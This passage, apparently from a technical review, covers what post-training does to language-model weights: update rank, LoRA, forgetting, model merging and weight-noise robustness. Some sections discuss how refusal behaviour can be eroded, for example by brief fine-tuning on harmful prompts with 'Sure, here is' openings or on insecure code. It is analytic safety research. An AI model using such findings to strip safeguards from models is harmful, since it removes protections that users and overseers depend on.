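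The same patterns appeared in six agent models, trained on tasks such as web research, software engineering and online shopping, and in two models that Zhu and colleagues class as RLHF. The RLHF models were trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons instead of new responses at each step, so the argument about on-policy steps doesn't directly cover them. Their similar spectra suggest that small updates may be enough to produce the pattern, even without on-policy sampling.

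### Rank, energy and effect

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning updates had nearly full rank, at 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. Cai and colleagues found that a single rank-one component of each update was enough to reproduce almost all of the improvement in reasoning. Both can be true because rank counts the independent directions in an update, not how much each one contributes to performance.

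Numerical rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, however small they are. A piece's energy is its share of the update's squared length. Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 update has one singular value of 10 and 999 singular values of 1. Its rank is 1,000, the maximum, but its leading piece has 100 of the 1,099 units of squared length, or about 9% of the energy. Neither number measures how much that piece contributes to the model's behaviour, so finding that out takes an experiment.

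Cai and colleagues ran that experiment by enlarging the leading piece of each matrix's update until it was as long as the full update, then adding only that piece to the base model. In the example, the enlargement would be a factor of 3.3. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found that the other pieces held almost all of the energy, and that the leading piece was too small to have an effect without being enlarged. Cai and colleagues' result is therefore about the direction of the leading piece, which does not produce the gain at its original size.

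Cai and colleagues report that rank-one models recovered 99.17% of reasoning capability on average, but their measure divides the rank-one model's accuracy by the fully trained model's, so it includes accuracy the base model already had. If the base model scored 60% and the trained model 80%, the base model would get 75% on this measure. A rank-one model at 99.17% would then have about 97% of the gain from training, but it would have a much smaller share if training had added only a point or two.

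Besides the leading direction, several others with large singular values improved reasoning substantially when Cai and colleagues added them alone. SFT and distilled models needed many more directions to achieve their gains.

Ye and colleagues then tested what else changes when only the enlarged leading piece remains. These are their scores for one family of 7-billion-parameter models:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | After RLVR | Leading piece only |
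|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IF-Eval) | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Ye and colleagues infer that the rest of the update maintains safety and general knowledge. The first column suggests a different explanation. If RLVR started from the Instruct model, removing the whole update would return the safety score to 78.3, so the model's safety can't come from the discarded pieces. The enlarged leading piece must then cause the damage itself, either because it is enlarged too much or because the other pieces normally offset its side effects.

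One exception was a Llama model, whose safety score rose from 45.2 to 66.1 when only the leading piece remained. Its training, however, had included two SFT stages as well as reinforcement learning.

### Why small adapters are enough

LoRA gives independent evidence that reinforcement learning can work with very few directions. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter trains 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% as many as the matrix contains.

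A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per response, so 100,000 responses provide at most 100,000 bits. Even a rank-one adapter, applied to every weight matrix of a large model, has far more trainable parameters than that. SFT can supply much more information because every token of an example response is a training target.

The success of low-rank training is compatible with the nearly full rank of ordinary updates, because it shows only that a low-rank solution exists, and full training may not find it. Ye and colleagues compared a rank-one adapter with the leading component of a full update trained on the same data. The cosine similarity between the two was close to zero, so quite different weight changes can evidently produce similar gains. Their output directions were somewhat better aligned than their input directions.

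Which parameters are trained matters as well as how many. *ISO* trained only the singular values, which for a square matrix is half as many numbers as a rank-one adapter has, and found limited improvement on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Changing the singular values can only strengthen or weaken existing directions, while an adapter can add new ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts its adapters in the principal directions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 200 steps at three ranks and three learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed early. This fits their view that the principal directions are poorly suited to reinforcement learning. It could also mean that the same learning rate changes behaviour more when the adapter acts on the most influential directions.

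### On-policy data and forgetting

The direction of an update matters mainly because of its effect on the model's outputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this effect by how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning used a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty.

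One study compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training dozens of models with different settings, then comparing each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated older ones. For the language models, the older tasks included general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in mathematics.

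The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested this in a small network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They trained it further on a task where any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, then measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models it explained 71%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives only the 96% figure and doesn't mention that it comes from the small network.

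The digit task also shows why on-policy training tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose the network, given an even digit, assigns a total probability of 80% to even labels, including 5% to "zero". Reinforcement learning rewards any even label, so it can reach a perfect score by scaling up the probabilities of all the even labels in proportion until they total 100%. By the formula in the first section, the KL divergence from the starting model is then log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, the least possible for a perfect score. SFT on labels that call every even digit "zero" also gives a perfect score, but the KL divergence is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats.

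Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient methods, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms, converge to the solution with the lowest divergence from the starting model, even without a KL penalty. They explain that each step reweights responses the model already finds likely, while SFT can pull the model towards a distant set of responses.

The minimum KL divergence from the base model depends on how often the base model already produces the desired behaviour. If it refuses a kind of request 10% of the time, making it always refuse requires a divergence of at least log 10, or 2.3 nats, on those requests. On-policy training finds a solution close to the base model when there is one, but it can't make a rare behaviour common without a large change in the outputs.

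Two further experiments suggest that the training data matters more than the algorithm. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In the second experiment, SFT on data from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. This agrees with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that SFT on a model's own correct answers leaves most stored weights unchanged.

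Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attributed this to its use of incorrect responses, which training makes less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing methods with and without on-policy data (fresh samples from the model being trained) and with and without incorrect responses. The on-policy methods caused less forgetting, including one that used only correct responses, so on-policy data seems to matter more than incorrect responses.

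The size of the weight change, the sparsity of the update and the rank of the gradient didn't consistently predict forgetting in these experiments. A model whose weights changed only slightly may therefore have forgotten more than one whose weights changed more. The language-model results come from one 3-billion-parameter model trained on narrow tasks, and the tests of older abilities were mostly standard benchmarks. These results provide little evidence about whether a disposition such as refusing harmful requests would survive the same training.

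## Whether models stay connected along a straight line

The size and direction of an update don't show whether the loss stays low between two models, so researchers also measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. Some test the line from a base model to its post-trained descendant, while others test the line between two descendants of the same model. These lines cross different parts of weight space, but researchers often treat low loss along one as evidence about the other.

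### Three models and three lines

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y. The base model is at (0, 0), and two kinds of post-training produce descendant A at (1, 0) and descendant B at (0, 1). The table gives the highest loss on each straight line between models for two possible loss landscapes. In both landscapes, all three models have zero loss.

| Loss at (x, y) | Base to A | Base to B | A to B |
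|---|---|---|---|
| 16x²y² | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 16(x + y)²(1 − x − y)² | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the loss 16x²y², A and B are at the ends of separate valleys that meet at the base model. Each valley is flat, but the straight line from A to B crosses a region of higher loss between them. With the other loss, A and B share a valley, and a ridge separates it from the base model. Merging A and B would work perfectly even though both had left the base model's basin.

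Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex region of low loss. If all three models were in one basin, the loss would stay low along the straight lines between them. But low loss along all three lines doesn't guarantee that the models share a basin, because the loss can still rise in the middle of the triangle, as Juneja and colleagues point out.

### From a base model to its descendant

The most direct evidence comes from *Thinking at the Right Size* (Zhou, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted an efficient way to make smaller versions of post-trained models, and they examined the loss landscape to explain why their method worked. They interpolated between a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and its post-trained versions, including an instruction-following model and a "thinking" model that reasons at length before it answers.

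This test used loss on the Pile, a public collection of pretraining text, so it is relevant to the pretrained basin itself. The loss rose smoothly towards the post-trained model, without a sharp barrier. Loss on SFT data and accuracy on tasks where the model has to write out an answer also changed smoothly.

Zhou and colleagues present curves without calculating barrier heights, so they could have missed a bump of a few hundredths of a nat. The whole gap that Wang measured between base and post-trained models on Wikipedia text was about that size. The result does rule out the kind of barrier that Frankle and colleagues found between networks that separated at initialisation, where the network at the midpoint did no better than guessing.

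A clear line is also what one would expect between models that are close together. For the loss to rise above the ramp between its two end values, it has to curve downwards somewhere on the way. If its second derivative along the line never falls below −κ, the barrier on a line of length d is at most

κd²/8

Halving the distance therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. Some updates in earlier sections are less than 1% of the weights' norm, and over such a short distance, a large barrier would require a strongly curved landscape. The line test is more informative for models that have moved further.

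Zhou and colleagues' smaller models had moved further. The researchers removed every second layer but kept the last in each 4-billion-parameter model, which left 2.7 billion parameters. They then trained these students on about a billion tokens to imitate the originals, at a learning rate 300 times the one Zhu and colleagues used for reinforcement learning. They made one student from the base model and others from the post-trained models. The line between the base student and a post-trained student was still about as smooth as the line between the originals. However, neither student started from the other's weights, so this comparison is closer to the A-to-B test.

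The students' updates were also similar. In the Qwen and Olmo families, the update of an instruction-following or hybrid student had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to 0.75 with the base student's update. The similarity was 0.57 to 0.64 for thinking models and 0.30 for a Llama model. Even at a similarity of 0.73, two updates of equal length differ by about 73% of that length, so the runs moved in partly different directions.

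The similarity was high enough to be useful. When Zhou and colleagues added the base student's update to untrained students made from post-trained Qwen models, those students did about as well on mathematics as if each had been trained separately. This worked less reliably for Olmo and Llama. Where it works, post-training has probably left the surrounding loss landscape similar enough for one update to help from either starting point.

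During the SFT stage of student training, a dip did appear in models of intermediate size, built by replacing some of a student's layers with the original model's layers. It disappeared as training continued, and it wasn't on the line between base and post-trained weights.

### Going past the aligned model

The line continues beyond the post-trained model. A method called ExPO, short for model extrapolation, usually starts from an SFT model and its preference-trained descendant, and takes a further step in the same direction:

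extrapolated model = aligned model + α × (aligned model − SFT model)

Here α is a small positive number. If the extrapolated model scores better than the aligned one, preference training moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon. Such a gain is evidence about the reward, but only weak evidence about loss on pretraining text.

The extra step is also short. In the model chains of Qi and colleagues, the update after SFT was at most 0.17 times the size of the total change, so with α at 0.5, extrapolation would add less than a tenth of that total. A model could easily still perform well after such a step even if its basin were not especially wide.

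### Descendants trained for different goals

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, an early language model, and tested 24 points on the straight line between the two copies' weights. They measured loss and performance on the fine-tuning tasks, not on pretraining text. They found no barrier of high loss or poor performance along the line when the copies saw the same examples in a different order. They also found none when each copy saw a separate half of the examples, so memorizing the same examples can't explain the connection.

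The two copies were then trained on different datasets for the same task, which was judging whether one sentence follows from another. Along the line between them, performance on one dataset fell almost steadily while performance on the other rose, and no point was much worse than both ends. Models trained on different tasks were not connected, although more pretraining brought their low-loss regions closer together.

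Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning with several rewards. People want different things from a model, and training a separate policy for every mixture of preferences would be expensive. Rame and colleagues instead trained one policy per reward and averaged the weights in whatever proportions a user wanted. For this to work, the averaged models have to keep much of what each policy learned, so they extended linear connectivity from a single loss to a set of rewards:

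R_k(Σ λ_i θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i R_k(θ_i), for every reward k

Here θ_i is the policy trained on reward i, and the λ_i are non-negative proportions that sum to 1. Suppose one summarising policy scores 1.0 for completeness and 0.2 for factual accuracy, and another has the reverse scores. The condition then requires the midpoint between their parameters to score at least 0.6 on both. This condition is equivalent to a ramp-based barrier of zero for each reward, with the negative of that reward as the loss.

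The language experiments all started from a LLaMA-7B model that had already been instruction-tuned with SFT, and trained it further using reinforcement learning with LoRA. They therefore don't test a line back to the base model. The tasks were summarising news articles and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as a helpful assistant. Each task had two reward models, except for one version of the assistant task, which had four.

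For each pair of rewards, Rame and colleagues plotted one reward against the other and found that the interpolated policies lay above the straight line joining the two trained ones. They take this as confirming their condition, but lying above the line is a slightly weaker requirement. In the example above, an averaged policy that scored 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for accuracy would lie above the line but miss the required 0.6 for accuracy.

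The practical result is stronger, since on the two summarising tasks the interpolated policies offered about the same trade-offs as policies trained separately on different mixtures of the rewards. On news, interpolation scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340, where lower is better. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. In image captioning, an average of five models, each trained on a different score, gave the best overall balance of the five scores.

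Rame and colleagues also prove that their condition approximately holds when each reward is a quadratic function of the weights and the rewards curve along the same directions. They argue that this simplification is reasonable when the weights stay close together. It may be much less reasonable after long training on conflicting goals.

Averaging two fine-tuned models can even produce a model that earns a higher reward than either. In *SALSA*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024) applied supervised fine-tuning to two copies of the same model, either Gemma-7B or Llama2-7B, using the same conversations but different random seeds. They used a reward model to score answers to a benchmark of 80 questions at points along the line between the two copies, and the mean reward was highest at the midpoint. With three Llama2-7B models, reward rose towards the middle of the triangle between them and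 fell outside it, including when extrapolating past one model away from the others. Like Rame and colleagues, they measured reward instead of loss on pretraining text.

### From instructing to thinking

Instruction-following and thinking versions of a model behave visibly differently, so the line between them is a good place to look for abrupt changes. Yang and colleagues interpolated between the two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 releases and measured accuracy and answer length on math problems. They also report a "Think" percentage, which appears to be the share of answers that contain explicit reasoning. In the table, t is the thinking model's share in the interpolation. Accuracy and "Think" are averages over five benchmarks, and the lengths are for school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500).

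| t | Accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 tokens | "Think" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4 | 349 | 1,741 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 383 | 1,933 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 1,084 | 3,213 | 64 |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 1,222 | 4,617 | 100 |
| 1 | 88.2 | 1,510 | 6,668 | 100 |

Yang and colleagues describe the change as smooth and predictable. That is fair for accuracy, which rises steadily and slightly exceeds the thinking model's at 0.7. But explicit thinking emerges almost entirely between 0.3 and 0.7. On the easy problems, length barely changes up to 0.3, then nearly triples by 0.5.

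A smooth internal change can produce a step like this. If the log-odds that a model opens its answer with explicit reasoning rose linearly from −10 at t = 0 to +10 at t = 1, the probability would be about 2% at t = 0.3, 50% at t = 0.5 and 98% at t = 0.7. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal activity are consistent with this explanation. Activity along the main direction of variation, measured at the marker that opens a stretch of reasoning, had a correlation of 0.974 with t.

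The paper also interpolates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a reasoning model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it. It labels the starting point "Instruct", but Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model, so the line connects a base model to its fine-tuned descendant. Average accuracy rose at every step, from 34.6 to 52.0, 57.6, 66.2 and 67.3.

On the 2024 edition of AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the stages were less clear. At the midpoint, answers averaged 15,330 tokens, ten times the length at the base end, but the "Think" figure was still zero and accuracy was 20%, the same as at the base end. Accuracy and explicit thinking increased only nearer the reasoning model. So, at least on hard problems, models in the middle of the line wrote longer answers without becoming more accurate. With 30 problems, a difference of one or two correct answers means little, but the change in length is too large to dismiss.

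Loss on pretraining text was not measured along either line. The scores are consistent with no barrier in that loss, or with a modest barrier that doesn't show up in mathematical accuracy.

### Where barriers appear

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights aren't always connected. The clearest example is the separate clusters of BERT classifiers that Juneja and colleagues found. Longer training didn't generally merge the clusters. Among classifiers trained to spot duplicate questions, some near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but those near a cluster's centre became more settled in it. A model's cluster also predicted its strategy better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Juneja and colleagues measured loss only on held-out examples from the fine-tuning task, so two models in separate clusters could both still be in the pretrained basin.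 A comparable experiment for alignment would test the line between a model with one narrow harmful habit and one that had become harmful in general.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked for the point at which runs separate. They copied a network during training and changed one copy's weights slightly. They then finished training both copies on identical data in an identical order, so any difference at the end must come from that change. For a small image classifier at the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a barrier. Pretrained networks tolerated changes orders of magnitude larger.

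However, when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, an openly released language model, on the GSM8K word problems, larger changes led to higher barriers, and so did changes made earlier in fine-tuning. They measured these barriers using the training loss on those problems, without any pretraining text.

Kwok and colleagues' most surprising result is that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable. They found this in OLMo and in BERT models taken from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two language tasks, the BERT models with the most pretraining ended up with the highest barriers. If pretraining simply deepened the basin, more of it should have kept the copies together more reliably. Kwok and colleagues suspect that the models had fitted the pretraining text too closely and become brittle.

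In image networks, barriers grew with the distance between the two finished copies, but in language models distance again had little or no relation to barrier height. In terms of the limit κd²/8, differences in curvature (κ) probably mattered more than differences in distance (d).

Two models with a barrier on the straight line between them can still be connected by a curved path. Qin and colleagues also trained adapters, small modules inserted into a frozen T5. When two sets of adapters started from different random values, performance dropped sharply along the line between them, but they found a curved path between the same two models with no significant drop. Researchers rely on straight lines to tell basins apart because curved paths seem to exist between most trained networks.

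The tallest ridge in this group comes from AudioCLIP, which matches sounds, images and text and isn't a language model. In *AlphaWiSE*, Jain, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained it in eight phases, each with new kinds of sound. After a shared first phase, one run continued with ordinary fine-tuning and another with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier phases.

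After the last phase, Jain and colleagues measured the matching loss on a mix of stored and current training examples, with no general pretraining text. The EWC model had the lower loss of the two, at 0.69 nats, and the loss at the midpoint was 3.66 nats. The midpoint loss was therefore at most 2.97 nats above the average of the two models' losses. Guessing at random among 64 candidates would give a loss of 4.16 nats.

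Ordinary post-training may never produce a ridge like that, because it is usually shorter and its stages conflict less. But the experiment shows that starting from the same pretrained model doesn't guarantee that models will stay connected along a straight line once they have been trained separately for long enough.

### Why a successful merge is weaker evidence

On one of Jain and colleagues' tests, that same midpoint scored higher than both endpoints. They gave each model an image and checked how often its top-ranked text was correct. After the last phase, the midpoint model scored 23.0%, the fine-tuned model 19.7% and the EWC model 12.6%. From this test alone, one would have concluded that the merge had succeeded and that the two models shared a basin. When the queries were sounds, the midpoint scored 14.2%, well below both endpoints (23.4% and 19.9%).

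Scores like these depend only on which answer is most probable. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 nats on it. If that probability falls to 0.4 and the rest is spread over many wrong answers, the correct answer is still the most probable, but the loss rises to about 0.92 nats. A barrier of 0.8 nats could therefore leave accuracy unchanged.

Developers also usually try only a few merge proportions and keep the best, so they can miss a ridge elsewhere on the line. The curves from Zhou et al., Rame et al. and Chegini et al. are better evidence in this respect because they cover a range of points.

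Many merging methods mix different parts of the network in different proportions, which takes the merged model off the straight line. Jain and colleagues tried this too. With one proportion for the whole network, the best loss they reached was 3.49 nats. With 40 proportions, roughly one for each block of layers, it fell to 0.89. Low-loss mixtures evidently existed, but not on the straight line between the two models. A layer-by-layer merge can therefore succeed even when there is a large barrier along that line.

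A failed merge is also ambiguous, because a merged model can do worse than a specialist at the specialist's own task just by being halfway to the other model, even with no barrier between them. When Qin and colleagues went from a model trained on one dataset to a model trained on another, the score on each dataset fell as they moved away from the model trained on it, but they found no barrier.

### Connected models can behave differently

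Two models with no barrier between them can give different answers, even if their losses are equal. If each answers 80% of questions correctly but they miss entirely different questions, only one of them is right on 40% of the questions. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed in their internal representations.

Connected models can differ greatly, and by design. Rame and colleagues' connected policies were trained on different rewards. Yang and colleagues interpolated between two models that reasoned in different ways, and the models along the line remained useful throughout. Zhou and colleagues found a smooth path from a base model to models that follow instructions. In other experiments, they built student models from the base model alone, and these failed almost completely on tasks that the instruction-following model did well.

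A disposition such as refusing harmful requests could behave like explicit thinking in Yang and colleagues' table. It could be nearly absent over the first third of the line from the base model and nearly universal over the last third, while the average loss on pretraining text changed smoothly. A model moved back along the line could then lose the disposition well before it reached the base model, and the loss curve would not show where.

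## How far weights can move before abilities fail

The line test covers only the direction towards another model, so researchers test other directions by adding random noise to a model's weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, did this with the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), the GSM8K word problems, HumanEval (short programming tasks) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse).

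### A flat floor and a cliff

Chen and colleagues changed each weight by α times a random number from a standard normal distribution, so a typical weight moved by about α. Scores hardly changed while α was small, then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on GSM8K and 0.76 on MMLU without noise, and it kept those scores up to an α of 0.0015. Its safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001. Its coding scores show the collapse:

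| α | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models had wider floors. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores declined smoothly, without a clear floor. The 32-billion-parameter model's floor was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion one's. The total length of a random change is about α√d, where d is the number of weights. With both a wider floor and more weights, the 32-billion-parameter model's weights could therefore move about four times as far as the 7-billion one's.

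α may be a poor ruler for comparing models, though, because individual weights tend to be smaller in larger networks. Chen and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters. At an α of 0.01, its loss on pretraining text rose only from 3.05 to 3.13 nats, whereas Qwen2.5-7B couldn't code at all at 0.006. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast is a reason to measure noise relative to the size of the weights.

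### Whether post-training forms its own regions

Chen and colleagues propose that pretraining creates a broad region of basic ability and post-training forms narrower regions nearby for safety, mathematics and coding. In Llama and Qwen, the safety region was about as wide as the general-knowledge region, but the coding region was narrower. In Mistral, the safety region was much narrower, which they take as a sign that further fine-tuning would endanger its safety more.

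The evidence for this order of events is indirect, because Chen and colleagues tested no base models. The widths could also reflect differences between the tests. Suppose noise leaves each token of an answer with a 99% chance of being right. A one-token MMLU answer would be right 99% of the time, but a 200-token program would be right only about 13% of the time. Coding would then seem to have a narrow region even if pretraining had produced the whole ability. Chen and colleagues did find wider regions for easier tests.

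Safety scores are also hard to interpret near the point where abilities fail. A model that has lost all its abilities may fail a safety test because it can no longer write a recognisable refusal, even though it would not give usable help with an attack.

### What random directions leave out

Chen and colleagues plot one random direction per model, so they also tested statistically how typical such a direction is. From 100,000 samples for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they claim 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. They used the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

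The noise scale of 0.01 is hard to reconcile with their other results, since coding performance had already fallen to zero at 0.006. The safer figure is 0.003, which is the highest noise scale they mention when describing the same test and the value they use to calculate the size of the region.

Even if the scale is right, the claim covers only one model and one test, and up to a tenth of random directions could do harm. The claim also doesn't cover the directions that training takes. Noise of 0.003 per weight moves a model with 7 billion weights by about 251 units in total, but only by about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance.

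How much a move in the weights raises the loss can depend heavily on its direction. If we approximate the loss as quadratic near the model's weights, random noise raises the loss as much as a move of the same length in a direction of average curvature. Moving in a direction with 10,000 times the average curvature raises the loss by the same amount in a hundredth of the distance.

### Fine-tuning and worst-case directions

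Chen and colleagues then searched for the most damaging direction in which to move the weights. In every model, all four abilities collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Even in the flat region around a model's weights, a very small step in a damaging direction can therefore destroy its abilities, although random noise almost never moves the weights in such a direction.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three of them from Qwen2.5-7B:

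- The direction towards the developer's own long-context version looked much like a random one.
- One pass through Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, gave a narrower region.
- Ten steps of training on AdvBench, which taught the model to start its answers with "Sure, here is", gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while knowledge, mathematics and coding held up.

A similar test compared the directions that came from training on insecure code and on secure code. The safety region was much narrower in the insecure-code direction, while the MMLU region was about equally wide in both. A model can therefore leave its safety region while staying inside the others.

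These plots don't show where the fine-tuned models are, because Chen and colleagues stretched each update to the length of the random noise before plotting it. If an update were a hundred times shorter than the noise, the fine-tuned model would be within the first hundredth of the plotted range.

### The true distances

Chen and colleagues list the real distances separately. For comparison, they put the radius of the region at about 251 units.

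| Starting model | Destination | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | after AdvBench training | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | after Alpaca training, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | its base model | 25.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model | 358.99 |

They conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside the region, but the DeepSeek model in their table is outside it. That model also scored highest in mathematics among the points Yang and colleagues tested on their line, so it evidently kept its abilities after moving further than the radius.

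The base model is only about a tenth of the radius from the instruction-tuned model, closer than the smallest noise step in Chen and colleagues' published scores. They left base models out because, they say, base models can't hold a conversation and so can't be scored on any benchmark. If so, every measured ability fails within 26 units of movement toward the base model. Their statement is probably too strong, since Yang and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 34.6% on mathematics without any post-training. But even a partial failure would mean that a short move can leave a region, since the radius is an average over random directions and doesn't mark a boundary in any particular one.

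The AdvBench run may be a more extreme case, because it moved the weights by less than 1/3000 of the radius. However, the list of distances doesn't include safety scores, so it's unclear how much safety the model had lost at that point.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer a reason why small updates can change behaviour so much. They trained adapters that add one constant vector to each layer's activations. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA. Because the added vector doesn't depend on the input, the adapted model still relies entirely on its frozen weights to distinguish one question from another. They infer that adaptation mostly activates abilities the model already has, which needn't require moving the weights far.

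### Fine-tuning does more harm per unit of distance

The GPT-2 model allows a comparison at true distances. Chen and colleagues measured its loss on pretraining text after adding noise and after fine-tuning it on mathematics. They give distances as multiples of √d, converted to ordinary units here:

| Distance, random noise | Loss | Distance, fine-tuning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | 0 | 3.05 |
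| 56 | 3.07 | 0.56 | 3.39 |
| 113 | 3.13 | 1.13 | 4.27 |
| 225 | 3.68 | 2.25 | 5.99 |
| 394 | 7.41 | 3.94 | 7.64 |

Fine-tuning did at least as much damage as random noise while moving the weights only a hundredth as far. Chen and colleagues call random noise an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning, arguing that training meant to improve a model should do less harm than noise. These figures show that fine-tuning does more harm than noise at equal distances.

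They also prove a bound that holds in every direction. If a model's average score under noise of scale σ is p, then after a move of length r its average score under the same noise is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.003 and p at 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and only 0.02 after a move of 0.01. The distance between the base and instruction-tuned models is about 2,600 times longer than that, so the bound guarantees almost nothing about real post-training.

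Tolerance of noise is somewhat related to forgetting. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the weights throughout pretraining, later training on Alpaca raised the loss on pretraining text from 2.97 to 3.37, compared with 2.94 to 3.49 after ordinary pretraining. But the relationship is looser than the "strict correspondence" they describe. Under the strongest weight noise, a model pretrained with heavy dropout, which adds noise to the network's activity, had a loss of 3.72, while a model pretrained to resist the worst nearby weight changes had a loss of 5.01. After the longest mathematics fine-tuning, the dropout model had the higher loss, 7.47 compared with 5.88.

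### Whether scoring creates the floor

The flat floor depends on marking each answer right or wrong. When Chen and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, the curve was smooth. They use this to explain why Peng and colleagues, who scored models by likelihood in 2024, had found a gradual decline. As with merged models, the right-or-wrong score can stay level while the model's probabilities get worse.

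Chen and colleagues accept that this threshold effect contributes to the floor but argue that it isn't the whole explanation. They asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database and always took the most probable next token. The copies all refused but worded their answers differently, so the noise was strong enough to change which token was most probable without stopping the refusals.

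This is a good reply to the claim that the noise was too weak to change any tokens. But grading adds a second threshold, because many different texts count as a refusal. The probability of refusing could have fallen from 99.9% to 60% without changing any of these verdicts, and that fall would matter a lot if the model sampled its answers at random, as deployed assistants often do. The example also covers only one request.

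A model with higher loss can even be more accurate. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an early text model, with a method that estimates gradients from loss values alone. On one language task, limiting each example's influence produced a model with higher loss (0.70 against 0.45) but about two points more accuracy.

Noisy copies with similar average scores may also have different strengths. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola report that many small random changes to the weights of a large, well-pretrained model improve it on some task, while such improvements are very rare in small models. Selecting the best of many random copies and taking a vote among their answers was competitive with standard reinforcement learning. So a model's score on one test can stay about the same while its score on another changes.

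### Learning rates and sharpness

The learning rate has a large effect on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. In Chen and colleagues' Alpaca runs, raising it just over threefold, from 0.000003 to 0.00001, increased the distance nearly 13-fold, from 0.25 to 3.14 units.

A higher learning rate also damages general abilities more for the same amount of learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on conversations at several learning rates. Among checkpoints with the same SFT loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

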